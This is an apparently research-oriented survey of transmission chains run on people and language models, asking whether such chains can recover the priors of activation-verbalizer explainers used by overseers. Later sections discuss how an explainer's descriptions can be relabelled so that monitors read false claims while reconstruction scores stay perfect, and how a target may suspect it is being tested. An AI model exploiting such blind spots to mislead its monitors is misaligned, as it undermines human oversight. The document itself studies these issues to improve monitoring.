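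Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, came closer to a numerical check for sentences. They ran a large online game of telephone in which each person listened to a recorded sentence and repeated it for the next. They then compared how well several language models, trained on separate collections of text and speech, predicted the changes people made. The best predictors were models that represent the preceding words in an abstract form, such as phrase structure. So some of what the chains revealed about people's expectations agrees with patterns in language from other sources. But Meylan and colleagues assumed that the chains move towards people's expectations, and used them to judge the models. They also point out that people may expect different sentences from those in any known collection, so a poor match would not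 have shown that the chains were wrong.

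## Chains run on language models

Researchers have run two kinds of transmission chain on language models. In a prior-recovery chain, the model answers a question about some data, and a computer uses the answer to generate the data for the next question, as in the lifespan chain on GPT-4. In a retelling chain, the model summarises, translates or continues a text, and the next copy of the model works from the result. Prior-recovery chains follow the procedure in the proof but need answers that are easy to count. Retelling chains produce sentences, as explainers do, but nobody designed them to meet the proof's conditions.

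Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins made an early attempt to recover a language model's priors in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022). BERT is a 2018 model that fills in missing words instead of answering questions. Later chains use chat models and pass the data along in the prompt.

### Lifespans, coins and genes

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 links for each of their topics, using GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. They estimated that the lifespan chains converged after two links. Chains for the other everyday quantities that Lewandowsky and colleagues had tested with people took longer by the same estimate: three links for cake baking times, five for film lengths, eight for pharaohs' reigns, ten for poem lengths and eleven for film earnings. The film earnings chains therefore had only one link left after they converged.

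For each quantity, GPT-4's most common answers matched people's, though Zhu and Griffiths had only published graphs of the human results to work from and compared them by eye. The clearest difference was in the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. GPT-4's answers were more realistic. That difference is mildly reassuring, because human-looking answers on every topic might only reflect the design of the task.

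In the coin chains, GPT-4 reads how many of ten flips came up heads and predicts the number of heads in another 100 flips. If it predicts 70, a computer simulates ten flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the next copy of GPT-4 reads the result. The chains began with coins that land heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. Over the 12 links, most predictions moved close to 0 or 100, which suggests a prior that nearly every coin lands the same way each time.

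Zhu and Griffiths list the coin chains as converged after one link, which seems inconsistent with that gradual spread. The Mann–Whitney test, which they describe for another task, may explain the discrepancy. It checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another, so it can miss a change in which equal numbers of values move up and down.

Their task about genes comes with a better check. GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had a gene switched on without a certain protein, and how many of another 16 had it switched on with the protein. From these counts it estimated $w_0$, the chance that the gene switches on by itself, and $w_1$, the chance that the protein switches it on. The computer then drew new counts for the next copy, on the assumption that the two causes act independently:

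$$P(\text{on} \mid \text{protein}) = 1 - (1 - w_0)(1 - w_1)$$

With $w_0 = 0.3$ and $w_1 = 0.7$, the gene would be on in 79% of the fragments exposed to the protein. In another version, the protein switches the gene off, so the share of exposed fragments with the gene still on is $w_0(1 - w_1)$, or 9% with the same numbers. The chains took seven or eight links to converge.

Zhu and Griffiths then asked GPT-4 for new judgements outside the chain, about groups of 8, 16 or 32 fragments. If the chain had found GPT-4's prior, combining that prior with the new counts by Bayes' rule should predict these judgements better than using other priors. They compared it with a uniform prior, under which all strengths are equally likely, and with the "sparse and strong" prior from research on people, under which each cause is likely to be either very strong or absent. In the table, a higher correlation and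 a smaller error (the root-mean-square gap between prediction and judgement) indicate better predictions.

| Prior | Gene switched on: correlation | Gene switched on: error | Gene switched off: correlation | Gene switched off: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered by the chain | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Uniform | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Sparse and strong | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

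The chain's prior performed best on three of the four measures, but the uniform prior had a lower error for proteins that switch the gene off. The chain's lead over the uniform prior was mostly small. One likely reason is that 16 or 32 fragments provide so much evidence that the prior has little effect. The differences between the three priors would probably be larger with smaller groups of fragments. The predictions were also averages of the posterior, so this test can't show whether GPT-4 samples its answers from the posterior, as the proof requires. Still, the test showed that a prior recovered from one set of answers helped to predict another set, which a resemblance to human graphs can't show.

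Finally, Zhu and Griffiths used chains for questions that GPT-4 tends to avoid answering directly. They gave it a year in which human-level AI would arrive and asked when superhuman AI would follow. They then drew a new year for human-level AI at random between 2024 and GPT-4's answer, and asked again. The chains settled at a median of 2042 for superhuman AI. Similar chains settled at 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

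These dates are much less secure than the lifespans. Suppose that GPT-4 had simply added ten years to whatever year it read. If $x$ is the answer in years after 2024 and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, the next answer is

$$x' = 10 + u\,x$$

On average $u$ is one half, so the mean of $x$ settles at 20, or the year 2044, and the median at about 2043. The chain would then appear to reveal a forecast for superhuman AI, although the rule contains only a fixed gap and no expectation about the date. The chain would recover a prior over dates only if GPT-4 treated the year of human-level AI as a random point between 2024 and the arrival of superhuman AI, which seems unlikely.

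### A false prior for coins

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, by Cui and Yu, offers a simpler explanation of the coin result, in which the learner copies the proportion it sees. After seeing seven heads in ten flips, for example, it always predicts 70 in 100. The count moves up or down by chance at each link until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays, because a learner that has seen only heads or only tails predicts more of the same. The average count across chains doesn't change, so if many chains start with three heads out of ten, 30% of them end on all heads and 70% on all tails.

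The copying rule also fits the timing. Let $\theta$ be the proportion of heads at some link. Under the rule, the average of $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is largest for a fair coin and zero for a completely biased one, shrinks by a tenth at each link, so about 28% of it remains after 12 links. The rule therefore predicts a gradual spread to both extremes, with equal numbers of chains at each if the starting proportions average one half, as Zhu and Griffiths's did. The rule involves no expectation about coins, and Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior".

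Cui and Yu's test varies the starting count. A chain of learners that sample from a posterior should reach the same distribution from any starting count, while the copying learner's chain should not. They ran the coin and lifespan tasks on six models from 2024 at a temperature of 1. On coins, GPT-4o-mini behaved like the copying learner, and the share of its chains that ended on all heads rose with the starting count, as predicted. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on a bell-shaped distribution around one half from every starting count, and Llama-3.1-70B settled on low proportions. No model settled on two extremes from every starting count. Cui and Yu didn't test GPT-4 itself, but its expectation of totally biased coins now looks more like an artefact than a prior.

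The other two models show that the test can give a false pass. GPT-4o's chains ended on all heads from every starting count because the model avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only count where a chain could get stuck. Cui and Yu don't take this result as evidence of a belief about coins. Gemma-2-2B avoided predicting all heads, and its chains got stuck at zero heads.

On lifespans, the chains for all six models reached similar distributions from every start. This doesn't establish that the models were sampling, although Cui and Yu conclude that they were. A learner that always adds ten years to the current age is deterministic, yet its chain also settles on one distribution from any start, because the computer's random draw at each link gradually removes the influence of the starting value. The lifespan result does rule out the crudest deterministic rule, which would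 predict that each man dies at his current age.

Asking a model the same question many times tests more directly whether it samples from its posterior. If a model's prior implies that a 40-year-old man has a 10% chance of dying before 60, about one in ten of its predictions for his age at death should be below 60. A model that answers 78 every time isn't sampling from that posterior, even if its chains converge well.

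### Whether language models update like Bayesians

The model's answers must vary, and their probabilities must also follow Bayes' rule. Studies of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its prompt without any change to its weights, provide some evidence on this. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that models trained on mixtures of tasks learned to behave like the best possible Bayesian predictor in three settings. But those models were trained on exactly that kind of task, whereas nobody trained GPT-4 specifically to infer lifespans from ages.

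*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies a Bayesian account to large practical models. It treats a response as the result of inference about hidden concepts, with the prompt as evidence. The account also covers activation steering, where researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. A similar account might suit a verbalizer, which also receives a vector, but the account would need to be tested separately there because a verbalizer has to describe the vector in words.

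Even researchers who accept a Bayesian account disagree about how a model chooses its answer. Zhu and Griffiths assume that it samples from the posterior. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, argue that it in effect picks the most probable hypothesis and generates data from it. If Ren and colleagues are right, a chain's end point can at best show which hypothesis a model favours, not how strongly. The two views agree when the prompt fits only one hypothesis, but the difference matters for explainers because their evidence is often ambiguous.

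Ren and colleagues tested their view with a puzzle about five objects and a light. Each copy of a model received a few examples, each showing which objects were present and whether the light was on. It labelled every object "on", "off" or "undetermined", according to whether that object triggers the light, and then wrote new examples for the next copy. There are 243 possible sets of labels. As a chain went on, the model's probabilities concentrated on a single set of labels, and did so faster at lower temperatures.

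They also introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding an irrelevant sentence to the instructions, "Turn off the screen after the experiment." In five of the six versions of the prompt, the probability of labelling the screen "off" approached 100% when the evidence was weak. In a separate experiment that began with eight examples, the final label was "off" in 70% of runs for one release of GPT-3.5, 80% for another, and 90% for Claude 3 Haiku, but only 20% for Mixtral-8x7B.

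This doesn't prove that a chain ends at the peak of the prior. Ren and colleagues couldn't measure the prior directly, because the task always requires at least one example. A sampling chain could also look nearly fixed for a while if each copy's examples strongly supported its own labels. Still, the planted sentence could determine where a chain ended even though it had no bearing on the task, so a chain run on an explainer will reflect incidental wording in the prompt as well as the explainer's training.

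Another experiment by Ren and colleagues is closer to written explanations because the hypothesis stays hidden in the text. A model read 20 acronyms with the words they stood for and wrote 20 more for the next round. The researchers varied how many of the starting acronyms were common words. Chains that started with four, six, eight or ten ended with 93% to 98% common words, but those that started with two reached only 44%. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that were not common words, the final share was between 22% and 50%. The model clearly favoured common words, but the starting acronyms and the choice of which ones to pass on also affected the outcome.

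A trend can also reverse. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu retrained the same base model at each of ten links, on 50,000 passages from the previous link. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose to 0.47 by the third link, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Retraining differs from passing data through a prompt, but with either kind of chain, someone who stopped after three links could draw the wrong conclusion.

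### What happens when models retell a text

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran retelling chains on six models. Each copy of a model had to rephrase the text it received, take inspiration from it, or continue it. For each model and task, they started five 50-link chains from each of 20 human-written texts. They scored every text for toxicity, positivity and length, and for difficulty, measured as the years of schooling a reader would need.

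To find where a score was heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final score from the initial one:

$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$$

If the slope $s$ is between −1 and 1, repeating this step moves the score toward $I/(1-s)$. They call this value the attractor's position and $1 - s$ its strength. Suppose $I$ is 6 and $s$ is 0.5 for difficulty. A text that needs 20 years of schooling would go to 16 after one chain and 14 after another, while a text that needs 8 years would go to 10 and then 11. Both would eventually reach 12.

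Continuing a text produced the strongest attractors and rephrasing the weakest. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties, and its scores quickly gathered near zero. Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B lengthened them. Raising the temperature strengthened the attractors for rephrasing and taking inspiration but not for continuing.

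A single output doesn't reliably predict how a model's outputs will change along a chain. When the models were asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine links Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

Perez and colleagues also summarise a 2023 study by Acerbi and Stubbersfield, which found that retelling by a language model favours much the same content as retelling by people. The favoured content included negative information, gender stereotypes and information about threats and social life. The model may have learned these preferences from human text. As with the human stories, the result gives the direction of a bias but no probabilities.

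Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran chains of 100 links on Gemini 3.0 Flash, with 100 chains for each starting text. Every link used the same instruction, to share the important parts of the information with the next AI agent. One set of chains began with ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hedged to absolutely certain. Their assertiveness scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale at the start, and all were close to 4.4 after 100 links. A small difference remained, with the originally assertive texts averaging 4.54 and the originally hedged ones 4.29.

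Chains that started at different levels of emotional intensity did not converge, unlike the chains for assertiveness, even though the model, the instruction and the number of links were the same. Five versions of a post about changing jobs, ordered from the flattest to the most excited, ended at 1.1, 1.8, 3.2, 1.5 and 3.7 on a seven-point scale, so the second most excited version ended up calmer than the middle one. Researchers therefore have to check convergence separately for each property they want to measure.

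An average can also hide a split between chains. Ghafouri and Ferrara started another set of chains from a text describing three views on data privacy, and a judge model scored how far each retelling had turned the views into an analytical framework. On a scale from 1 to 5, the final average was 3.29 and the standard deviation was 1.88. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 1.98, so most chains must have ended near one extreme or the other. Perez and colleagues saw a similar split with the two Llama models, whose texts formed two clusters of positivity.

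The instruction to share "the important parts" probably explains part of what Gemini dropped. A 195-word article about library renovations shrank to about 50 words and kept about 9 of its 26 tracked details. The name of the city always remained, but half of the hedges disappeared within a single link. A copy may drop a hedge as unimportant even if its prior favors articles that contain hedges. All of the studies used this instruction, so their results can't separate its effects from those of the model's prior.

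Details can also disappear because the writer never understood them. The 300-character notes in Liu's games had room for all the rules, since the designers' own notes typically took 253 characters. But in the games where the chain lost the most, notes by the model GPT-6.1 Sol stated only 24% of the rules, or 47% when the writer could read the full record. Asking writers to include their evidence made little difference. If a claim drops out of a chain of explanations, the explainer may have treated it as improbable or may not have understood it.

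### Translation and pictures

Some retelling chains change the form of the message at every link. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news report was about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a £50,000 car. Llama-3.1-8B translated it through Thai, and after 100 rounds the story was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it and caused an explosion.

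The driver, the fine and the slabs were gone, but the number 50,000 remained, so a text can lose most of its meaning and still keep a detail from the original. Translation through French preserved facts much better than translation through Thai, and stricter prompts also helped preserve them. At a temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. At a temperature of 1, it was still falling after 100 rounds. Neither result gives a prior, because each document kept most of its own facts at the lower temperature, and the chain hadn't settled at the higher one.

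Loops between pictures and captions are the closest existing analogue to a chain through an NLA, which would alternate between vectors and words. In an example from *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GPT-4o described a picture of someone playing on a beach, DALL-E 3 drew a new picture from the description, and the cycle repeated. The person was gone by the fifth generation. By the tenth, the picture showed groups of people in long cloaks under a sky full of strange shapes.

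*Learning How To Ask* (2024) explains how such changes can build up. A picture of "a happy day" must include details that the phrase doesn't specify. The next caption mentions some of these details, and the next picture adds more. In that study, loops that began with a picture stayed close to it, unlike the loop in the beach example, perhaps because the studies used different models. A reconstructor also has to fill gaps, because it must output a complete vector however little the description contains. Over several links, a verbalizer could come to describe features that the reconstructor added.

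*Saying the Unsaid* (2025) uses telephone games of this type to study how a system connects concepts. The games start from a scene with two chosen things on a plain white background, which makes it easier to see what the system has added.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) measured how similar each picture was to the one before. The similarity was generally above 0.75 from the second round onwards, which the study interprets as rapid convergence. But this measures only how much the picture changes at each step, and small changes can add up to a large one. According to the theory, a chain whose messages preserve more information also takes longer to become independent of its starting picture. A better test would be to compare loops that began with different pictures, because once the loops have converged, pictures from different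 loops should be as similar as pictures from the same loop.

### Why an attractor is not yet a prior

An attractor is where repeated processing leads, while a prior gives a probability to every hypothesis before any evidence. The difference is clearest when the attractor is a cycle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase texts 15 times and found that the wording tended to alternate between two versions. In successive paraphrases of one sentence about the US Senate, the filibuster was "a safeguard" that stopped 51 senators from "dominating the minority", then "a protection" that stopped them from "overpowering the minority", then "a safeguard" again.

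Wang and colleagues scored how closely each English paraphrase matched the one two steps earlier, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The two-step cycle persisted when they changed the prompt, raised the temperature or switched between models. It also appeared in other tasks whose input could plausibly be recovered from the output, such as translating a text into another language and back.

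Learners that sample from a posterior can't settle into a fixed cycle, and much of the alternation comes from the set-up. By default, Wang and colleagues generated ten paraphrases and passed on the most probable one, which is a form of maximising. The cycle weakened when they chose among the candidates at random. A paraphrase also has to differ from its input, and returning to the text from two steps ago easily meets that requirement. When they showed the model its last two versions and asked for something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps. The attractor changed because the task changed, not because the model had formed a new belief about the filibuster.

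A chain that ends on a single text is just as hard to interpret. Suppose 95 of 100 chains end with an explainer writing that the target suspects a test. The explainer might give that claim a prior probability of 0.95. It might instead favour the claim only slightly but always choose the likelier verdict. Or its prompt might contain a word, such as "evaluation", that has the same effect as the sentence about the screen.

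Perez and colleagues describe their attractors as fixed points partly to avoid assuming that language models have priors in the way people do. In an ideal case, though, the two ideas are related. Take the earlier formula for a learner with $a$ imagined sentences for a rule and $b$ against it, who hears $n$ real sentences of which a share $m$ follow the rule. It can be rewritten as

$$\frac{a + nm}{a + b + n} = \ell + s\,(m - \ell), \qquad \ell = \frac{a}{a+b}, \quad s = \frac{n}{a+b+n}$$

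This is the same straight line that Perez and colleagues fit, applied to one link. The attractor's position $\ell$ is the average of the prior, but its strength, $1 - s$, depends on both the prior and the length of the message. With $a = b = 1$ and ten sentences per message, the attractor is at 0.5 and its strength is 0.17. With $a = b = 50$ and 1,000 sentences, the position is the same but the strength is 0.09, even though this learner has a much firmer expectation. The formula also suggests why continuing a text produces a stronger attractor than rephrasing it. A continuation has to preserve less of the earlier text, which acts like a smaller $n$.

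A retelling chain can therefore help overseers predict what will happen if they have one model summarise another model's explanations and then summarise the summaries. It can show which claims tend to disappear and which tend to take over with that model and prompt. It can't measure how likely the explainer was to write a given claim without any evidence, so overseers can't use it to work out how much to discount that claim in a single explanation.

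A prior-recovery chain could supply such a figure for a question with countable answers, such as whether the target suspects it is being tested. Researchers would first have to show that the explainer samples its answers and that the recovered prior predicts separate judgements, ideally by a wider margin than in the gene task. No published study has run either kind of chain on an activation verbalizer. The results for chat models can't substitute for such a study, because a verbalizer gets its evidence from a vector and had a warm start, which none of the chat models in these studies did.

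## Choosing what the explainer's chain passes on

In a chain run on a verbalizer, each link outputs a description, but the next link needs a new vector. The reconstructor could supply one, or the target model could produce one while it processes a passage that fits the description. Chains for other explainers could instead pass on examples of the target's behaviour or a single number. These four designs converge to different distributions. All four are proposals, although NLA training already includes a single round trip through the reconstructor.

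### The closed loop

In a closed loop, the verbalizer describes an activation, the reconstructor turns the description into a new activation, and the verbalizer describes the new activation. The activation serves as the hypothesis and the description as the data, because the reconstructor infers from a description which activation produced it.

Suppose the reconstructor draws an activation at random, in proportion to how probable each one is given the description. Let $p(h)$ be the distribution of activations in the NLA's training text, and $\pi(z \mid h)$ the probability that the verbalizer writes description $z$ for activation $h$. By Bayes' rule, the reconstructor draws from

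$$p(h \mid z) = \frac{\pi(z \mid h)\,p(h)}{p(z)}, \qquad p(z) = \sum_h \pi(z \mid h)\,p(h)$$

This is the posterior from the proof for iterated learning, with the training distribution in place of the prior, so the same steps show that the loop leaves the training distribution of activations unchanged. Its descriptions converge to $p(z)$, the verbalizer's average output on its training text. Researchers can measure $p(z)$ without a chain by running the verbalizer on activations from that text and counting how often a given feature appears in the descriptions. If 41% of those descriptions hint that the target suspects it is being tested, 41% of the descriptions in a long loop will too. The loop doesn't separately measure what the verbalizer writes when an activation carries little information.

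Bengio, Yao and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models*, proved the same kind of result for networks that learn to restore corrupted data. If the network learns the restoration accurately and the chain can reach every value, alternating between corrupting and restoring makes the chain's values converge to the distribution of the original data. In an NLA, the verbalizer does the corrupting and the reconstructor does the restoring.

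Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the two halves fit together in this way. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) studied variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which an encoder turns a picture into a random code and a decoder turns the code back into a picture. When they passed pictures of coloured digits through an ordinary VAE repeatedly, the pictures drifted, because the encoder had been trained only on real pictures. They therefore trained the encoder on the decoder's pictures as well. NLAs have the same weakness, since the verbalizer trains on activations from real text and never on the reconstructor's vectors.

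The closed loop is still useful as a test because its long-run descriptions should match descriptions of the corpus. Researchers can compare the two, as programmers check a sampler against direct draws. A difference would show that the verbalizer and the reconstructor are inconsistent with each other.

### What an averaging reconstructor does to the loop

A standard NLA would fail this test, because its reconstructor returns the same vector every time it reads a given description. Lek and colleagues worked out the best choice of vector when activations and reconstructions all have length one. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that lead to description $z$, the expected squared error of answering with the vector $u$ is

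$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - u\rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\,\mu(z)\cdot u$$

This is smallest when $u$ points in the same direction as $\mu(z)$, so the best answer is the average, scaled up to length one.

That vector may not resemble any real activation. Suppose that 30% of a target's activations are $(1, 0)$, which represents suspicion of a test, and the rest are $(0, 1)$. As before, the verbalizer writes the cue with probability 0.9 for the first kind and 0.2 for the second. Given the cue, a sampling reconstructor returns $(1, 0)$ about 66% of the time and $(0, 1)$ otherwise. An averaging reconstructor given the cue always returns $(0.89, 0.46)$, an activation that never occurs on the training text.

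The loop's end point then depends on how the verbalizer describes such blends. If it treats each blend as the nearer of the two real activations, 67% of descriptions will contain the cue, as in a chain of learners that pick the most likely hypothesis. If it weights the two kinds by the squares of the blend's coordinates, 45% will. A sampling reconstructor would give 41%.

Averaging also makes unusual activations rarer. Take one coordinate of the activation, with mean 0 and variance 1 in the training text, and suppose that each description conveys its value plus some random error. If the reconstructor explains a fraction $\rho$ of the variance, each round multiplies the current value by $\rho$ and adds an error with variance $\rho(1-\rho)$. The long-run variance $v$ must satisfy

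$$v = \rho^2 v + \rho(1-\rho), \qquad v = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

For $\rho = 0.7$, a typical FVE, $v$ is 0.41, so the loop loses more than half the variance of the training text. A sampling reconstructor would put back the missing $1 - \rho$ at each round and keep the variance at 1. (The calculation leaves out the scaling to length one, which would change the exact figure.)

### Flow-NLA, a reconstructor that can sample

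Lek and colleagues designed Flow-NLA because averages can hide useful information. In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the lowest possible error is 2 with or without the description. A standard NLA would give its verbalizer no reward for this word.

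Flow-NLA's reconstructor learns to remove noise instead. The software mixes each activation $x$, after a fixed rescaling, with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = a_t\,x + b_t\,\epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

The reconstructor receives this mixture and the description, and learns to separate the activation from the noise. At moderate noise levels, "horizontal" helps because the mixture alone could also have come from an upward activation. The verbalizer's reward depends on how much its description helps across a range of noise levels. In the example, "horizontal" gives about as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

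Lek and colleagues prove that a perfect noise-remover at any intermediate noise level determines the whole distribution $p(h \mid z)$. Researchers sample from this distribution by starting with pure noise and having the reconstructor remove the noise in steps.

The team checked the spread of such samples on Qwen2.5-7B, drawing 16 for each description. Outside the 64 directions in which real activations vary most, the samples' variance was 1.26 times the correct value early in training and correct at the end. Within those 64 directions, an overlap score rose from 0.77 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Matching the spread doesn't guarantee that the distribution has the right shape, and a loop would repeat any error at every round.

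FVE wouldn't show that the spread was wrong. With an earlier reward that Lek and colleagues abandoned, FVE rose from 32% to 50% even as the variance outside the main directions fell to 78% of the correct value.

Even a perfect Flow-NLA would only return the distribution of activations in its training text, a collection of web pages called FineWeb, and its descriptions would still contain many false claims. On the three models Lek and colleagues tested, 61% to 73% of Flow-NLA's claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

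### Attractors of iterated autoencoders

Most research on running an autoencoder repeatedly on its own output has used pictures. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained a large network to reproduce 500 small photographs almost perfectly. Each photograph became an attractor, and running a damaged copy through the network repeatedly often restored the original. They also tried 60,000 other starting images, two-thirds of them unseen photographs and the rest random noise, and found no other attractors, although some of their other networks had extra ones. In a similar network trained on handwritten digits, the output for an unseen digit could look like a faithful copy after one pass but became a digit from the training set after many.

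An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 is far from this kind of memorisation. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) study autoencoders more generally. They argue that common training methods tend to make an autoencoder bring nearby codes closer together at each pass. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, each pass moves a code towards regions where the training data are denser. In networks that generalise well, the attractors act as prototypes that cover the data and needn't be individual training examples.

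To see what such attractors contain, Fumero and colleagues ran the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion in a loop from 4,096 random vectors. They then rebuilt pictures from six datasets by combining a few of the resulting attractors, which worked better than combining the starting vectors. The loop had therefore recovered some of what the network learned in training, without using any input pictures.

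The attractors don't necessarily show how probable each kind of picture is under the network. The number of runs that end at one attractor depends on how many starting points lead there, which may have little to do with how common such pictures are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues specify that an NLA's verbalizer samples its words at a temperature of 1, so an NLA's loop would probably move among related descriptions instead of stopping at one.

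Loops can also simply degrade a message. Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026), in *Déjà-VAE*, passed 179 pictures through an older Stable Diffusion autoencoder 25 times. Between the fifth and the last cycle, the pictures' similarity to the originals fell by 12.48 decibels on a standard scale. When they modified the autoencoder so that its encoder exactly undoes its decoder, similarity fell by only 0.57 decibels over the same cycles.

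After the first pass, a perfectly consistent autoencoder keeps returning the same picture. This is ideal for editing pictures but useless for measuring a prior, because the loop's output always depends on the starting picture. Cemgil and colleagues prove something similar for a consistent VAE as the noise in its decoder goes to zero. A loop therefore needs both consistency and noise to measure a prior. Bazzani and Mossing point out that an NLA could satisfy its training objective by repeating the source text word for word, and a closed loop through such an NLA would stay close to its starting point.

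### Wrong descriptions that a closed loop preserves

A closed loop also can't show whether descriptions mean what they say. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Kevin Denamganaï, proves this with a relabelling argument. Let $\sigma$ be a rule that replaces every possible description with another, so that no two descriptions get the same replacement. Apply the rule to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before it does anything else:

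$$(AR \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ AV) = AR \circ AV$$

The round trip from activation to activation is unchanged, so every reconstruction score stays the same. But someone who reads the new descriptions as ordinary English gets different claims. Denamganaï also proves that a reader's success depends on interpreting the words as the NLA uses them, which no reconstruction score can measure.

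The equation holds at every round of a loop. Suppose that in a long loop, 30% of descriptions say that the target suspects a test and 70% say that it trusts the user. If the explainer swaps the two phrases and the reconstructor swaps them back, the loop runs through the same activations and its starting point stops mattering just as quickly, but 70% of its descriptions now say that the target suspects a test. Researchers couldn't tell from the run that the claims were reversed. The NLA with the false warm start suggests that a milder version of this could arise in training, because it kept its false statements while its reconstructions improved.

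*Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space* (Hayashi, 2026) proves a related result for systems that treat a VAE's internal vectors as numbered codes. Hayashi constructs two VAEs that reconstruct every input perfectly and match on all the standard measures. In one, the decoder's side always reads a vector as the code that the encoder's side assigned to it, and in the other it never does. A table of assigned codes against read codes shows the difference.

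In a VAE that Hayashi trained on handwritten digits, the two sides agreed 77% of the time on real data but only 52.5% when the model generated from its own prior. If NLAs behave similarly, their descriptions may become harder to interpret as a loop moves away from real activations.

To detect a relabelling, a reader outside the loop has to interpret the words in their ordinary sense. Bazzani and Mossing used a judge model as this reader for the last 50 iterations of training, rewarding claims that were true of the source text and penalising false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using the judge throughout training made them vague. A chain can also include an outside reader at every link.

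### Through the target: writing the description out as a passage

In a passage chain, a separate language model, the writer, turns each description into a passage of text. The target processes the passage, and the verbalizer describes the target's activation at the last token. The description is now the hypothesis, and the activation is the data. If the writer and the target together produce activations with the probabilities that the verbalizer assumes for each description, the chain converges to the verbalizer's prior over descriptions. A passage chain fits the theorem's assumptions more closely than a standard NLA's loop does, because the verbalizer receives only activations that the target produced from text.

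The writer also exposes relabellings, because it follows the ordinary meaning of each description. If the verbalizer swaps "dogs" and "bread", as in the earlier example, it describes a text about dogs as "bread". The writer then produces a passage about bread, which the verbalizer describes as "dogs". The chain keeps alternating between the two topics, which reveals an error that a closed loop would have hidden. Researchers also have every passage, so they can check each description against the text that produced it.

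The drawback is that the writer adds its own prior. For example, a description such as "playful verse about an animal" leaves the writer to choose the animal. Suppose a verbalizer reports that the target suspects a test 66% of the time after a passage with an artificial scenario and 5% of the time after one without. If the writer produces such scenarios with probability 0.9 when the description says "suspects" and 0.2 when it doesn't, the share of descriptions that say "suspects" settles at 30%. With a writer that produces them more often, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.4, the share settles at 44%, although the verbalizer hasn't changed.

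Bengio and colleagues note that a chain can settle even if its two steps don't fit together, so researchers should check for this by comparing the activations each description came from with the activations it leads to. They should also repeat the chain with several writers and trust only the results that hold for all of them. Drawing passages from the NLA's own training corpus would avoid details the writer invents, but if the passages matched the descriptions well, the chain would again return the corpus average.

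An NLA's description depends heavily on the last token, so the end of each passage needs particular care. A writer that always ends with a full stop could push every description towards remarks about finished sentences. We could cut each passage at a random point, or use the NLA that Bazzani and Mossing trained to accept the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. With wider averages, their NLAs became better at revealing that the target was making something up, until the average extended beyond the invented passage. But averaging made it harder to recover a secret word that showed up mainly at one position, so the best width depends on the question.

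### Through examples

Explainers that read examples of the target's behaviour need a different chain. The explainer writes an explanation from a few passages and their response numbers. A fresh copy of the explainer then uses only that explanation to invent new passages and numbers, which go to the next link. The explanation is the hypothesis and the examples are the data, so the chain should converge to the explainer's prior over explanations. As in any chain that measures a prior, the target must not supply the new numbers.

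The number of examples passed on at each step affects how easily a chain can move between explanations. Suppose an explainer considers only two explanations, "rabbits" and "animals", and finds them equally plausible before seeing any passages. Under "rabbits", every passage is about a rabbit, while under "animals", one in ten is. After seeing one rabbit passage, the explainer still chooses "animals" once in 11 times. After five, it does so about once in 100,000 times, so a chain that reached "rabbits" would effectively stay there.

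The explainer also needs information about how the examples were chosen. Most methods select the passages that produce the strongest responses, while a model asked to invent examples may write typical ones. If the next copy of the explainer assumes the wrong selection rule, the chain's end point will reflect that mistake as well as the prior.

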